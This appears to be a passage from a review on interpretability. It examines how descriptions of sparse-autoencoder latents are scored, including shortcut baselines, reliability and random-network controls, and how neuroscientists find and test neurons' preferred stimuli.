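Neither figure shows that the people and the model were right about the latents. In the earlier example, a description fits 1,000 inputs but only 100 of them activate the unit. A person and a language model could both predict that all 1,000 activate it, in which case they would agree on every input and be wrong about 900.

Jin and colleagues' results suggest that people and GPT-5-mini often make the same mistakes. In the main evaluation, the model's predictions were right about 92 per cent of the time for latents from the two kinds of SAE used in the human study. If the same holds for the 30 latents in that study, the model was wrong about roughly 8 per cent of the excerpts. But people disagreed with it on less than 3 per cent of all excerpts, so they must have given the same wrong answer on at least about 5 per cent, which is well over half of the model's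 mistakes.

This is expected, because both drew their conclusions from the same activating excerpts. If those excerpts leave out part of what activates the latent, careful people and a capable model will both miss it, so adding more judges doesn't help unless they see different evidence.

In a pilot study in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), four people and two AI models described and rated sets of synthetic images for 100 SAE latents. All six gave the same visualization method the highest average rating. The ratings measured how clear the images' shared meaning was, not whether that meaning is what activates the latent.

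A language model can reasonably replace a human judge on a task where people have been shown to agree with it. But neither the model's answers nor a person's can show whether the task measures understanding of the unit. That requires comparing the answers with the unit's activations on inputs that could prove the description wrong.

### High scores without the description

Even a comparison with true activations can mislead if the test's design reveals the answer. In October 2026, Chen showed that this happens in several widely used systems for scoring descriptions.

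The main data came from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes descriptions of latents with their scores. Chen took 500 random latents of GPT-2 small and the results of 1,001 fuzzing tests on them. A typical test had 20 activating excerpts and 5 inactive ones. Each activating excerpt was 17 tokens long and cut to put the strongest activation in the middle, where it fell in 91.3 per cent of cases. The system marked the tokens where the latent was most active, so the middle token nearly always had a mark. In the inactive excerpts, the marks were at arbitrary positions, almost never in the middle.

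Answering yes whenever the middle token was marked, without using the description or the text, gave a balanced accuracy of 0.979. The language models that judged the same excerpts scored 0.838.

The website hadn't recorded which tokens had marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the system's published code and had to infer which version had been in use. The marks in activating excerpts follow from the stored activations, but the positions of marks in inactive excerpts depend on that inference. If those positions were random instead, the rule would score 0.880, still above the language models' average. But it would beat them in only 523 of the 1,001 tests, which is not significantly more than half.

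Another rule uses only the number of marks, not their positions, and gave a balanced accuracy of 0.969. Inactive excerpts had about 3.6 marks on average, compared with 1.9 in activating ones, and all the inactive excerpts for a given latent had the same number.

Chen also derived the highest score that such a rule can reach. Let $P_+$ and $P_-$ be the distributions of mark patterns in activating and inactive excerpts, and let $\mathrm{TV}$ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any group of patterns. Then

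$$\text{BA} \;\leq\; \tfrac12\big(1+\mathrm{TV}(P_+,P_-)\big)$$

If the two distributions are the same, no rule based on marks alone can beat 0.5. Current versions of delphi, a popular program for these tests, produce very different distributions. When Chen built tests with delphi, every inactive excerpt had a mark at one fixed position, where only 4.3 per cent of activating excerpts had one. Answering yes whenever that position is unmarked gives a balanced accuracy of $\tfrac12(0.957 + 1)$, or about 0.98. In the same tests, 10 of the 50 excerpts for each latent had also been shown to the explainer, so part of the test checked the description against examples used to write it.

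Simulation has a similar weakness. OpenAI's test sets combine top-activating excerpts with random ones and list the top five first. Predicting full activation on every token of the first five excerpts, and none elsewhere, gave an average correlation of 0.227, higher than GPT-4's 0.160. Chen chose this rule after looking at the data, and GPT-4 had no information about the order of the excerpts. But the result shows that a simulator can get a respectable score by picking out the active excerpts, without identifying the words that activate the neuron.

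None of this proves that the language models took these shortcuts. In the first 50 latents, the middle-token rule gave the wrong answer on 16 excerpts per judge, and the judges mostly answered those correctly. But judges tended to do better on latents where counting the marks worked well, so Chen leaves open whether they used the count.

A control with shuffled descriptions is more informative. Chen cut new excerpts at random positions, so that the strongest activation could fall anywhere, and had two models simulate the activations of 49 latents. The models were Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text, and Llama 3.1 8B. With the correct descriptions, the average correlation between simulated and actual activations was 0.331 for Jev and 0.194 for Llama. With descriptions taken from other latents, it fell to 0.013 and 0.019, so both models were using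 the descriptions.

Jev had scored 0.478 for the same latents on Neuronpedia's excerpts. Those excerpts were shorter and a larger share of them were activating, which explains an unknown part of the difference. The latents ranked fairly similarly on the two sets, with a rank correlation of 0.73, and Chen found no evidence that the shortcuts had distorted the order. With only 49 latents and one judge, though, the comparison could have missed a moderate distortion. A score of 0.84 may therefore be useful for comparing latents tested in the same way, but readers can tell little from it about the quality of a description unless they also know what someone could score without reading the description.

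### Testing the same latents again

Comparing latents also requires that a latent gets roughly the same score each time. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested this in July 2026 with SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They scored the same latents repeatedly while changing one part of the procedure:

- the corpus that supplied the excerpts (a mixed collection called the Pile, web pages, Wikipedia or computer code)
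- the random draw of activating excerpts from one corpus
- the language model that wrote the description
- the wording of the description, with its meaning unchanged

They summarized the results with the intraclass correlation coefficient, which is the share of all variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

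Here $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is how much one latent's score varies when the procedure changes. By the convention they follow, values of 0.75 or higher are good and values below 0.5 are poor. Estimates can fall slightly below zero when there are no stable differences. Each cell gives the value for Pythia, then for Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
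| Random draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

Rewording a description hardly affected its simulation and detection scores. But when the researchers drew another sample of excerpts from the same corpus, a latent's earlier simulation score did not predict its new one. The ten latents with the highest simulation or detection scores in one sample overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as two random selections would. Someone who picks the "most interpretable" latents for further study from a single run may largely be picking latents that scored well by chance.

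Average scores barely show this problem. Pythia's mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across the four corpora while the scores of individual latents rose and fell. Comparing the descriptions doesn't reveal it either, because they remained similar in meaning even when the scores changed.

Some of the sensitivity to the corpus may be legitimate. A latent for programming syntax should score differently on Wikipedia, and Bolukbasi and colleagues found neurons whose apparent meaning depended on the dataset. But van der Ben and colleagues found low reliability between the Pile and the collection of web pages, both of which are general text.

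Researchers often use these scores to argue that one SAE design is better than another. The experiment included three designs, and the choice of design affected the scores much less than the procedure did. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw accounted for 59 per cent of the variation in scores and the design for less than 7 per cent. The design's largest share in any test was 11 per cent, for detection on Apertus, where the corpus accounted for 50 per cent. A small difference in average scores between two papers could therefore come entirely from differences in the excerpts used.

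The study used about 100 to 270 latents per condition, one layer of each language model and a single judge, Gemini Flash, so the shares are approximate. A low coefficient can also mean that the latents are all about equally easy to describe, which makes their order unstable. Even then, the scores would be no more useful for choosing between latents.

Changing the judge may matter less than changing the excerpts. When Jin and colleagues replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5, the correlation between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.94, depending on the SAE design. Other common measures of SAE quality have similar problems. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin reran SAEBench, a standard collection of tests, on the same SAE with different random seeds. From this and two further checks, Chanin concluded that researchers should stop using two of the tests, both of which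 measure the effects of changing latents.

### Latents from networks that have learned nothing

Computing scores for a network with nothing to discover helps show what a high score means. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models of many sizes, with weights randomized in several ways. In many settings, descriptions of the latents scored about as well as descriptions of latents from fully trained models.

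The judges may still have been right. A random network produces different activations for different tokens, so an SAE can learn a latent that is active on a single word, such as "round". "The word 'round'" would accurately describe that latent, and a judge could use the description to predict its activation almost perfectly. This would support a detection claim about the latent, but the random network never learned to recognize anything. Heap and colleagues recommend routine comparisons with random networks and measures of how abstract a latent is, which might distinguish a latent for one word from a latent for a concept.

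*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports the complementary experiment, with an ordinary trained network and partly random SAEs. The researchers fixed either the latents' directions or their activation patterns at random values and trained the rest. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and did about as well at changing the model's behaviour in a targeted way (0.73 against 0.72). In a separate test on artificial data with known features, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features while accounting for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data.

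So a high score alone can't show that an SAE has found the features a model learned. A researcher making that claim needs to know how much higher the score is than for a random network or a partly random SAE, and in these experiments the difference was often small.

### Finding the stage that failed

A low score is ambiguous too. The latent may respond to nothing coherent, the explainer may have overlooked a clear pattern, or the judge may have misread a good description. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, present a system that helps researchers tell some of these cases apart. It gives each latent three descriptions from different language models and scores them with three metrics. An expert then works through three stages:

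1. Compare pairs of similar latents. If two of them divide one concept with no meaningful boundary, such as two arbitrary halves of the vocabulary of mathematics, the fault lies with the SAE.
2. For the remaining latents, look for a pattern in the activating examples and check whether the descriptions capture it. If they do, the latent needs no further diagnosis.
3. If they don't, find out why. The descriptions may have missed a pattern in the spelling or form of words, or a pattern in the context, such as topic or tone. If the examples have no coherent pattern, the SAE is again at fault.

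Suppose a latent is active on "freind", "adress" and "recieve". A description such as "everyday words" would score badly, and someone who saw only the score might think the latent is meaningless. An expert who looked at the examples would see that they are all misspellings and write a new description. If the examples had no pattern, researchers would need to train a better SAE or leave the latent out.

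Experts can't inspect every latent this way, so they label a small number, and a program learns from those labels to sort the rest. The program shows the experts typical cases first and uncertain ones later. In a case study, three experts used the system on an SAE with 16,384 latents.

The system uses agreement between the three descriptions as a sign that they are reliable, much as social scientists compare how several people coded the same interviews. Because the explainers may share biases, Kim and colleagues also include the metrics. However, the expert searches for the pattern mainly in activating examples, where an overly broad description looks correct. The expert has to rely on automatic scores to notice that the description also fits text that doesn't activate the latent, and those scores depend on which inactive excerpts the test happened to include.

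## How neuroscientists find and test a preferred stimulus

Neuroscientists were describing neurons by the stimuli that excite them most long before anyone ranked images by the activation of an artificial unit. A neuron's response, the counterpart of a unit's activation, is often measured as the number of electrical pulses (spikes) the neuron fires shortly after a stimulus appears. The search for stimuli that maximize this number goes back at least to work on single nerve fibres by Adrian and Bronk in 1928 and Hartline in 1938.

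Neuroscientists work with much less data than researchers who study artificial networks. An animal looks at a few thousand images in a session, and a neuron's response varies even when the image stays the same. So neuroscientists have had to think hard about which images to show and how to check the result.

### Stimuli chosen by hand

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel presented bars and edges by hand while recording from single neurons in the visual cortex of cats, and found neurons that respond to edges at a particular orientation. In 1972 Horace Barlow made a general case for understanding perception by interpreting single neurons. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (Karantzas, Franke and colleagues, 2026) describes the view that came out of this early work, in which a neuron stays mostly silent until something resembling its preferred pattern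 appears.

Gross and colleagues (1972) and Desimone and colleagues (1984) tried more complex stimuli and found neurons that respond to shapes such as hands or faces.

Each of these discoveries depended on someone trying the right stimulus. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, calculate how little of the space anyone can cover. Even if an image has only 100 by 100 pixels, each of them black or white, the number of possible images is

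$$2^{10{,}000} \approx 10^{3{,}010}$$

A hand-picked set of images can show that a neuron responds more to faces than to the other things in the set, but the neuron might respond even more to a pattern that nobody thought of drawing. Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, describe the traditional approach to choosing images as a mixture of intuition, earlier findings and luck.

### Simplifying an object that works

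A photograph of a face has many properties, and any of them could be what excites a neuron. To find out which, an experimenter using Keiji Tanaka's reduction method starts with an object that already excites the neuron and simplifies it step by step, for example by removing a part or flattening a texture. The experimenter keeps each simplification that doesn't weaken the response and stops when any further one does, and the simplified image that remains is the neuron's critical feature.

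Because the experimenter changes the stimulus, this reduction can separate properties that always appear together in ordinary pictures. But the result can depend on the order of the steps. Suppose a neuron responds to either a dark spot or a curved edge, and the starting object has both. If the experimenter removes the spot first, the neuron still responds to the edge, so the edge seems to be the critical feature. Removing the edge first would make the spot seem critical instead. Repeating the reduction with different objects and in a different order would reveal the problem but require many more presentations.

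The method also can't reveal anything that was missing from the starting object. Some researchers have distorted effective images instead of simplifying them, and Ponce and colleagues note that neurons often respond even better to the distorted versions. In those cases, removing parts of the original image might never have led to a better one.

Another approach needs no starting object. The researcher shows random noise and averages the noise patterns that came just before a spike. This works well if the neuron is roughly linear, meaning that its response to an image $x$ is

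$$r = g(w \cdot x + b)$$

where $w$ is a fixed pattern of weights (the linear filter), $b$ is an offset and $g$ is an increasing function. Among images of equal contrast, $w \cdot x$ is largest when $x$ has the same pattern as $w$, so the filter is also the preferred stimulus. But if a neuron responds equally to a bright bar and a dark bar in the same place, the two cancel out in the average. Ponce and colleagues report that the method has not given useful results in higher visual areas because it can't capture such non-linearities.

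### The closed loop in mouse visual cortex

Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019) replaced the linear filter with a neural network in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*. They recorded from the primary visual cortex (V1), the first stage of visual processing in the cortex, in five awake mice.

1. **Record.** Each mouse saw 5,000 different photographs, and another 100 that appeared ten times each to show how reliable the responses were. Each presentation lasted half a second. A microscope measured the activity of more than 2,000 neurons per mouse from changes in fluorescence.
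2. **Fit a model.** The researchers trained a small convolutional network to predict every neuron's response to a photograph. It also took into account where the mouse was looking, how wide its pupils were and whether it was running. For repeated photographs, its predictions reached 77.8 per cent of the accuracy that the noise in the recordings allowed.
3. **Optimize an image.** Starting from noise, they followed the gradient of the predicted response, as in activation maximization, and blurred the image after each step. The result is the neuron's *most exciting input* (MEI).
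4. **Show it to the animal.** On later days they located the same neurons again and showed each mouse the MEIs for 150 of them, 20 times each.
5. **Compare.** They measured whether each neuron responded more to its own MEI than to several control images.

The recording in the first step covers about an hour and a half of viewing. The researchers also adjusted the MEIs to the same brightness and contrast before showing them, since higher contrast alone might make a neuron respond more.

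The controls were the strongest rivals the researchers could find. One was the linear filter, which they got from a version of the network with its non-linear steps removed. Another was the best Gabor pattern, a small patch of stripes that fades out at the edges. Gabor patterns are the textbook preferred stimulus for V1. The researchers also searched 5,000 new photographs for the one with the highest predicted response when cropped to the area of the MEI, and showed that photograph both cropped and whole.

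| Control image | Neurons | Responded more to the MEI | Significantly more | Significantly less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear filter | 750 | 569 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor pattern | 150 | 131 | 93 | 2 |
| Best photograph, cropped | 150 | 114 | 52 | 11 |
| The same photograph, whole | 150 | 102 | 62 | 11 |

The MEIs were more effective overall in every comparison, but not for every neuron. If the MEI and the cropped photograph were equally effective, about four of the 150 neurons would respond significantly more to the photograph by chance. Eleven did, so the photograph was probably the better stimulus for a few neurons.

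The researchers also chose the neurons in the table in a way that favoured the MEIs. They kept only neurons that responded reliably and that both models predicted fairly well, then took the 150 in each mouse for which the full network outperformed the linear version by the most. These neurons' MEIs were the most likely to beat the linear filter, so 569 out of 750 is probably higher than the share in V1 as a whole.

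As a further check, the researchers recorded each neuron's responses to the other neurons' MEIs. Neurons consistently responded more to their own MEIs than to those of other neurons, which rules out that the procedure had found images that excite all the neurons. The model's predictions for all these images had an average correlation of 0.68 with the actual responses.

Many of the MEIs contained sharp corners, checkerboards or curved strokes, unlike the oriented edges that Hubel and Wiesel's work had led people to expect. The best cropped photographs looked strikingly similar to the MEIs, which suggests that such patterns are common in natural scenes. But the model predicted that only 1.6 per cent of the cropped photographs would produce more than half the response to the MEI, and only 0.04 per cent more than three quarters.

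Walker and colleagues also used each MEI as a template, predicting a stronger response to photographs that matched it better. The linear filter predicted the responses better than the MEI did, although the neurons responded less strongly to the filter itself. Höfling, Szatko and colleagues (2024) explain in *A chromatic feature detector in the retina signals visual context changes* that the filter is the best linear summary of responses across many stimuli, while the MEI is the single stimulus with the strongest response.

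### The same method in monkeys and in the retina

In 2019, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo did a similar experiment in V4, an intermediate visual area in monkeys. According to the McGovern Institute's *Algorithms of intelligence* (2019), they used an artificial network to generate a random-looking group of pixels that activated a chosen neuron when shown to an animal. MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test* reports that the images could produce very high activity in individual neurons. The method therefore also worked in monkeys and beyond the first stage of the visual cortex.

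This method depends on having a good model of the neuron, and good models are harder to build for neurons further from the eye. Karantzas and colleagues modelled 453 neurons in monkey V1 and 394 in V4, using between 7,500 and 15,000 photographs per recording session. They kept a model only if its predictions for new photographs correlated above 0.4 with the neuron's average response. 98 per cent of the V1 neurons met this threshold, but only 52 per cent of those in V4 did. Preferred stimuli from such models therefore describe the more predictable neurons, and the others could behave quite differently.

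Höfling and colleagues applied the method to ganglion cells, which carry signals from the eye to the brain. They showed films of natural scenes to isolated mouse retinas and optimized short clips instead of still images. The model predicted that one type of cell would respond most strongly when green light dims while ultraviolet light brightens, which is roughly what happens when a mouse's gaze moves from the ground to the sky. Further recordings confirmed that these cells respond very selectively to this change.

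An MEI also depends on what the researcher chooses to maximize. Some of the optimized clips flickered rapidly because the researchers had maximized the average response over 0.66 seconds, and a cell that responds only briefly to each change needs repeated changes to stay active for that long. When they maximized the response over a shorter period, the flicker disappeared.

Where the search starts can also affect the result. Some retinal cells respond both when light appears and when it disappears, and for these the search could end at either stimulus, depending partly on where it began. Walker and colleagues, however, got nearly the same MEI from different random starts.

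### Evolving images without a model of the neuron

Ponce and colleagues left out the predictive model and used the neuron's own responses to guide the search. They worked mainly in inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing where neurons often respond to complex objects. They made the images with a generator that was trained on more than a million photographs and turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a picture.

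Each experiment began with 40 images of random grey textures, generated from 40 lists of numbers. A monkey looked at each image for a tenth of a second while an electrode recorded the response. A program kept the ten lists whose images had produced the strongest responses, and made 30 new lists by combining and randomly altering the more successful ones. It repeated this for up to 250 generations, over one to three hours.

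Nobody can compute a gradient for a living neuron, so the program had to find which changes helped by trying them. Noise makes this harder. Suppose 40 images all produce the same true response, and each measurement has a random error of typical size $\sigma$. The highest measurement will be about $2.2\sigma$ too high on average, and the program will select an image that is no better than the rest. Keeping the best ten lists unchanged helps, because the program shows the neuron those images again in the next generation, and an image that scored high by chance is likely to drop out.

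The researchers ran 46 experiments in six monkeys, some on single neurons and some on small groups that one electrode picked up together. Responses to the synthetic images rose significantly in 45 of the experiments. Responses to a fixed set of reference pictures, mixed in throughout, stayed stable or fell slightly, so the neurons had not simply become more active over the session. In 25 experiments, the strongest response to a synthetic image differed significantly from the strongest response to a reference picture, and the synthetic image produced the stronger response in 24 of them.

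For one neuron, the synthetic images developed on three occasions into a brown object with a smaller pink or brown region on top, containing several dark spots. Two days after the first of these experiments, the researchers showed the neuron 2,550 natural images along with the best synthetic image from each generation. The later synthetic images still produced larger responses than the early ones. Five of the ten natural images that produced the strongest responses showed the head and torso of a monkey.

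In a few experiments, natural images drew stronger responses than synthetic ones. One recording site responded slightly more to photographs of the animals' daily caretaker in a protective mask and gown. The synthetic images for that site still resembled the photographs but left out much of their incidental detail, which helped to show which parts of the photographs mattered.

Ponce and colleagues also tested whether the evolved images predict responses to pictures that played no part in the search, which is the test most relevant to interpretation. Neurons tended to respond more to new images that were more similar to the evolved ones.

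### What showing the image to the neuron tests

When researchers optimize an image on a model, they maximize a prediction $\hat f(x)$, which is the neuron's true response $f(x)$ plus an error $e(x)$:

$$\hat f(x) = f(x) + e(x)$$

The search favors images for which the sum is large, including those where the response is moderate and the model greatly overestimates it. Optimized images can also be quite unlike the photographs the model learned from, and Walker and colleagues point out that networks do not necessarily generalize well to such images. The model's prediction therefore can't confirm the result, so the researchers have to show the image to the animal and measure $f(x)$.

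If the neuron responds strongly, the model's prediction for that image was correct. If it responds more strongly than to the controls, the image excites the neuron more than any alternative tried. These results don't show that no other image would excite it more, or that the neuron has only one preferred stimulus. They also don't test whether people would describe the image correctly.

For an artificial unit, the researcher can run the optimized image through the network and read the exact activation, without averaging out noise or using a separate model. Walker and colleagues needed to show each image 20 times to estimate a neuron's response, while a network gives a unit's response in one pass. This makes it very easy to confirm that a synthetic visualization activates its unit. More informative checks are also easy, such as comparing the image with simpler alternatives or running it through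 every other unit in the layer. Xiao and Kreiman evaluated the evolutionary method on artificial units because the same tests would have been impractical with living neurons.

### Should the images have to look natural?

Like researchers who visualize artificial units, neuroscientists disagree about how far to steer the search towards natural-looking images. In *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity and functional specialization*, Khosla and Wehbe (2026) argue for steering it very little. Using brain scans of four people who had each looked at thousands of photographs, they trained one network for each of four brain areas, including the fusiform face area, which responds strongly to faces. The networks predicted the activity of voxels, small cubes of brain tissue that each contain a great many neurons.

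For each voxel, the researchers optimized an image, starting from noise and without requiring the result to look like a photograph. Images for the face area contained overlapping circles that resembled faces, and images for an area involved in reading had curves and lines like parts of letters. Images for an area that responds to bodies had long curved shapes, and images for an area involved in perceiving places looked like windows.

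Khosla and Wehbe object to natural-image constraints because a generator trained on photographs adds its own biases. Earlier researchers used such a generator for the face area and got many pictures of dogs. Khosla and Wehbe suggest that this reflects ImageNet, which has 120 breeds of dog and no explicit category for people. An image made without a generator may be harder to recognize, but it is more faithful to the model.

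They constrained their search somewhat by applying small random transformations to the image before every step, as Olah and colleagues had done to suppress speckle. They also made images with a generator, found these easier to understand and consistent with the same preferences, and concluded that both approaches are useful.

In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds across the visual hierarchy*, Wang and Ponce (2026) tested how the choice of generator affects searches on living neurons. In each session, responses recorded at one site in a monkey's brain guided two searches at once. One used a generator that tends to produce textures without whole objects, and the other used one that produces realistic pictures of objects. The table shows how often the response rose significantly.

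| Area | Texture generator | Object generator |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior inferior temporal cortex | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

A researcher who had only the object generator would have found no effective synthetic image in V1. In inferior temporal cortex, both generators worked about equally well but often produced very different pictures. At one site, the texture generator produced a brown curved surface and the object generator produced a bird-like creature standing on grass, and the site responded about equally to both. The curve of the bird's neck appears in both pictures and is a more likely explanation for the responses than the bird itself, but someone who saw only the second picture would probably conclude that the site responds to birds.

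Across all sessions, pairs of images from the same site were only slightly more alike than pairs from different sites (average similarity 0.414 versus 0.397). The image regions most closely associated with the response also matched better within a site. Wang and Ponce conclude that these neurons probably respond to local features that can appear in many different objects.

Wang and Ponce could measure how the neurons responded to each picture. Khosla and Wehbe used brain scans from a public dataset and do not report showing their optimized images to anyone. They compared these images with the parts of photographs that most activated the same model voxels. The two agreed well, but Khosla and Wehbe used the model to find both, so the agreement does not test whether the brain would respond as the model predicts. The model reached about 65 per cent of the accuracy that the noise in the scans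 allowed, so it could be wrong about images as unusual as the optimized ones.

In one of their experiments, the researchers removed every photograph containing a person from the training data, and the images for the face area changed from face-like patterns to concentric circles. The circles are plausible, because earlier studies had found that this area responds strongly to concentric patterns. But each kind of image accurately reflects the model that produced it, so the researchers would have to show both to people in a scanner to find out which excites the face area more.

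## What a preferred stimulus leaves out in the brain

Even when an optimized image excites a neuron strongly, the neuron's responses to ordinary scenes can have properties that the image doesn't reveal.

### Images that suppress a neuron

Many neurons fire at a steady rate even when the animal is looking at a blank screen, so an image can lower the rate as well as raise it. In their November 2026 study, Karantzas and colleagues looked for properties shared by the images that lower it.

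The researchers used their models of neurons in macaque V1 and V4 to predict each neuron's response to 1.2 million photographs, then sorted the photographs by predicted response. For each neuron, they also generated a most exciting input and, by minimizing the predicted response, a *least exciting input*. They gave all the images the same overall contrast so that faint images wouldn't fill the low end of the ranking, but they concede that this doesn't remove every effect of contrast.

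This analysis works only for neurons whose firing rate has room to fall. The researchers therefore measured the skewness of each neuron's predicted responses, which is high if a few images produce large responses and the rest produce almost none. They looked for suppressing images only in neurons they call non-sparse, those with a skewness below 2. That left 315 neurons in V1 and 168 in V4, where the models had predicted many neurons' responses too poorly to use.

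For these neurons, the images that drew the weakest responses were about as coherent as those that drew the strongest. In V1 the weakest images showed particular orientations, spacings and textures, and in V4 particular contours or combinations of colours. In comparisons using the image-similarity model DreamSim, a neuron's ten weakest photographs were significantly more alike than random ones for 281 of the 315 V1 neurons and all 168 V4 neurons. The researchers saw no consistent relation between the images that excite a neuron and those that suppress it, so nobody could have predicted the suppressing images from the exciting ones.

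The researchers did not show the least exciting inputs to the monkeys. Instead, they checked the recorded response to whichever photograph had the lowest predicted response, using only photographs the models had not learned from. In non-sparse neurons, that response was typically below the resting rate. In sparse neurons, the models could not find the low end of the range. A second set of models, trained separately, also placed the least exciting inputs near the bottom of the range. This agreement makes a quirk of one model unlikely, but it can't replace a test on the animals because both sets of models learned from the same kind of recordings.

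The least activating image also helped to predict responses to other images. For each V4 neuron, the researchers scored about 200,000 images by their similarity to its most and least activating images. These two scores accounted for 23 per cent of the variation in predicted responses for non-sparse neurons and 13 per cent for sparse ones. When random images replaced both extremes, the figures fell to 4 and 2 per cent. Replacing only the least activating image made predictions worse for non-sparse neurons but hardly changed them for sparse ones.

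Recordings from three visual areas in eight mice gave similar results. In both species, an image that strongly excited one neuron often suppressed others, so a weak response may be as specific as a strong one.

### A cell that prefers light in one picture and dark in another

Textbooks divide the ganglion cells of the retina into ON cells, which respond when their part of the scene gets brighter, OFF cells, which respond when it gets darker, and ON-OFF cells, which respond to both. Researchers usually determine a cell's type with simple artificial stimuli. In *Context-dependent selectivity to natural images in the retina*, Goldin, Lefebvre and colleagues (2022) tested whether a cell keeps the same preference when it responds to natural images.

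Researchers flashed photographs at isolated retinas from mice and axolotls, a kind of salamander. They showed a few of the photographs many times, adding a different faint checkerboard each time. They then averaged the checkerboards for each photograph, weighting each checkerboard by the number of spikes it had produced.

This average shows which small change to the photograph would raise the cell's response fastest. For a small change $\delta$ to a photograph $x$, the response $r$ is approximately

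$$r(x+\delta) \approx r(x) + \nabla r(x)\cdot\delta$$

If the squares of the checkerboard vary independently around zero with variance $\sigma^2$, multiplying both sides by $\delta$ and averaging gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x+\delta)\,\delta\big] \approx \sigma^2\,\nabla r(x)$$

The right-hand side is proportional to the gradient that activation maximization follows at every step. The researchers measured it in a living cell, separately for each photograph.

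In most cells, the gradient pointed in the same direction, brighter or darker, for every photograph. In 14 per cent of mouse cells and 17 per cent of axolotl cells, the direction reversed between photographs, so that brightening the cell's part of the image increased the response to one photograph, while darkening it increased the response to another.

A linear filter followed by an increasing function can't produce such a reversal. Its gradient is $g'(w\cdot x+b)\,w$, and because $g'$ is never negative, the gradient can't point opposite to $w$. A small convolutional network predicted the reversals even though its training data included only responses to unaltered photographs.

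In the network, the reversing cells combined signals from ON and OFF pathways. To test this in the retina, the researchers blocked the ON pathway with a drug. In the reversing cells, only 4 per cent of preferences for brightening survived, compared with 26 per cent of preferences for darkening. Many of the preferences for darkening probably disappeared because cells lose sensitivity over a long recording, but the difference was significant.

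The reversals had a simple explanation. Suppose a cell responds to local contrast, meaning how far each pixel $x_i$ is from a middle grey $m$:

$$r(x) \propto \sum_i (x_i-m)^2, \qquad \frac{\partial r}{\partial x_i} \propto 2(x_i-m)$$

The response then rises when a bright region gets brighter or a dark region gets darker. This formula accounted for 79 per cent of the variation in the network's predictions for reversing mouse cells. In further recordings, 57 per cent of the reversing cells reliably changed preference when the researchers replaced a photograph with its negative.

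These cells therefore had a stable function, but neither "light" nor "dark" describes it. Goldin and colleagues conclude that a single most exciting stimulus cannot summarize what such a cell does. Their count of reversing cells may be too low, since they tested each mouse cell on at most eight photographs. The network predicted that 54 per cent of the mouse cells it modelled would reverse somewhere among 2,910 photographs.

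### Why the peak can be a poor place to tell stimuli apart

A *tuning curve* plots a neuron's average response against one property of the stimulus, such as the orientation of an edge. Neuroscientists often label the neuron by the stimulus at the peak of the curve. But near the peak, a small change in the stimulus hardly changes the response.

*Fisher information* measures how well a noisy response distinguishes a stimulus $s$ from one that is very slightly different. Assume that the number of spikes $n$ follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, $f(s)$:

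$$p(n\mid s) = \frac{f(s)^n e^{-f(s)}}{n!}$$

The logarithm of this probability changes with $s$ at the rate

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial s}\ln p(n\mid s) = \frac{f'(s)}{f(s)}\,\big(n-f(s)\big)$$

Fisher information is the average of the square of this rate. The average of $(n-f(s))^2$ is the variance, $f(s)$, so

$$I(s) = \frac{f'(s)^2}{f(s)}$$

At the top of a smooth curve the slope $f'(s)$ is zero, and so is the information.

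*Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding* (Butts and Goldman, 2006) gives typical values for neurons in V1: a bell-shaped curve with a standard deviation of 22.2 degrees, a peak of 39 spikes and a baseline of 16 per cent of the peak. With these values, an edge at the preferred orientation produces 39 spikes on average and an edge 5 degrees away produces 38.2, a difference much less than the typical variation of about six spikes between repeats. Edges 20 and 25 degrees away are much easier to tell apart, because they produce 28.1 and 23.6 spikes.

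Fisher information covers only small differences, though. A very high response is good evidence that the stimulus is near the preferred one and not something quite different. To take both kinds of discrimination into account, Butts and Goldman start with how much a response $n$ reduces uncertainty about the stimulus, then average this over the responses that a stimulus $s$ produces:

$$\text{SSI}(s) = \sum_n p(n\mid s)\,\big(H[S]-H[S\mid n]\big)$$

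$H[S]$ is the uncertainty (entropy) about the stimulus before the response, and $H[S\mid n]$ is the uncertainty after it. For a model neuron with little noise, this measure was highest 37 degrees to either side of the peak. With four times as much noise, it was highest at the peak itself, because neighbouring stimuli were hard to tell apart and only the largest responses stood out.

Real neurons can fall on either side of this transition. A V1 neuron with an average firing rate was most informative at the peak of its tuning curve. Another fired three times as much, so it was less noisy relative to its response. It was most informative on the slopes, although the peak was nearly as good.

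The task also matters, because the preferred stimulus can be the least informative for one task and the most informative for another. The slopes of the model neuron's tuning curve were best for distinguishing two directions 6 degrees apart, at every noise level, while the peak was best for distinguishing opposite directions.

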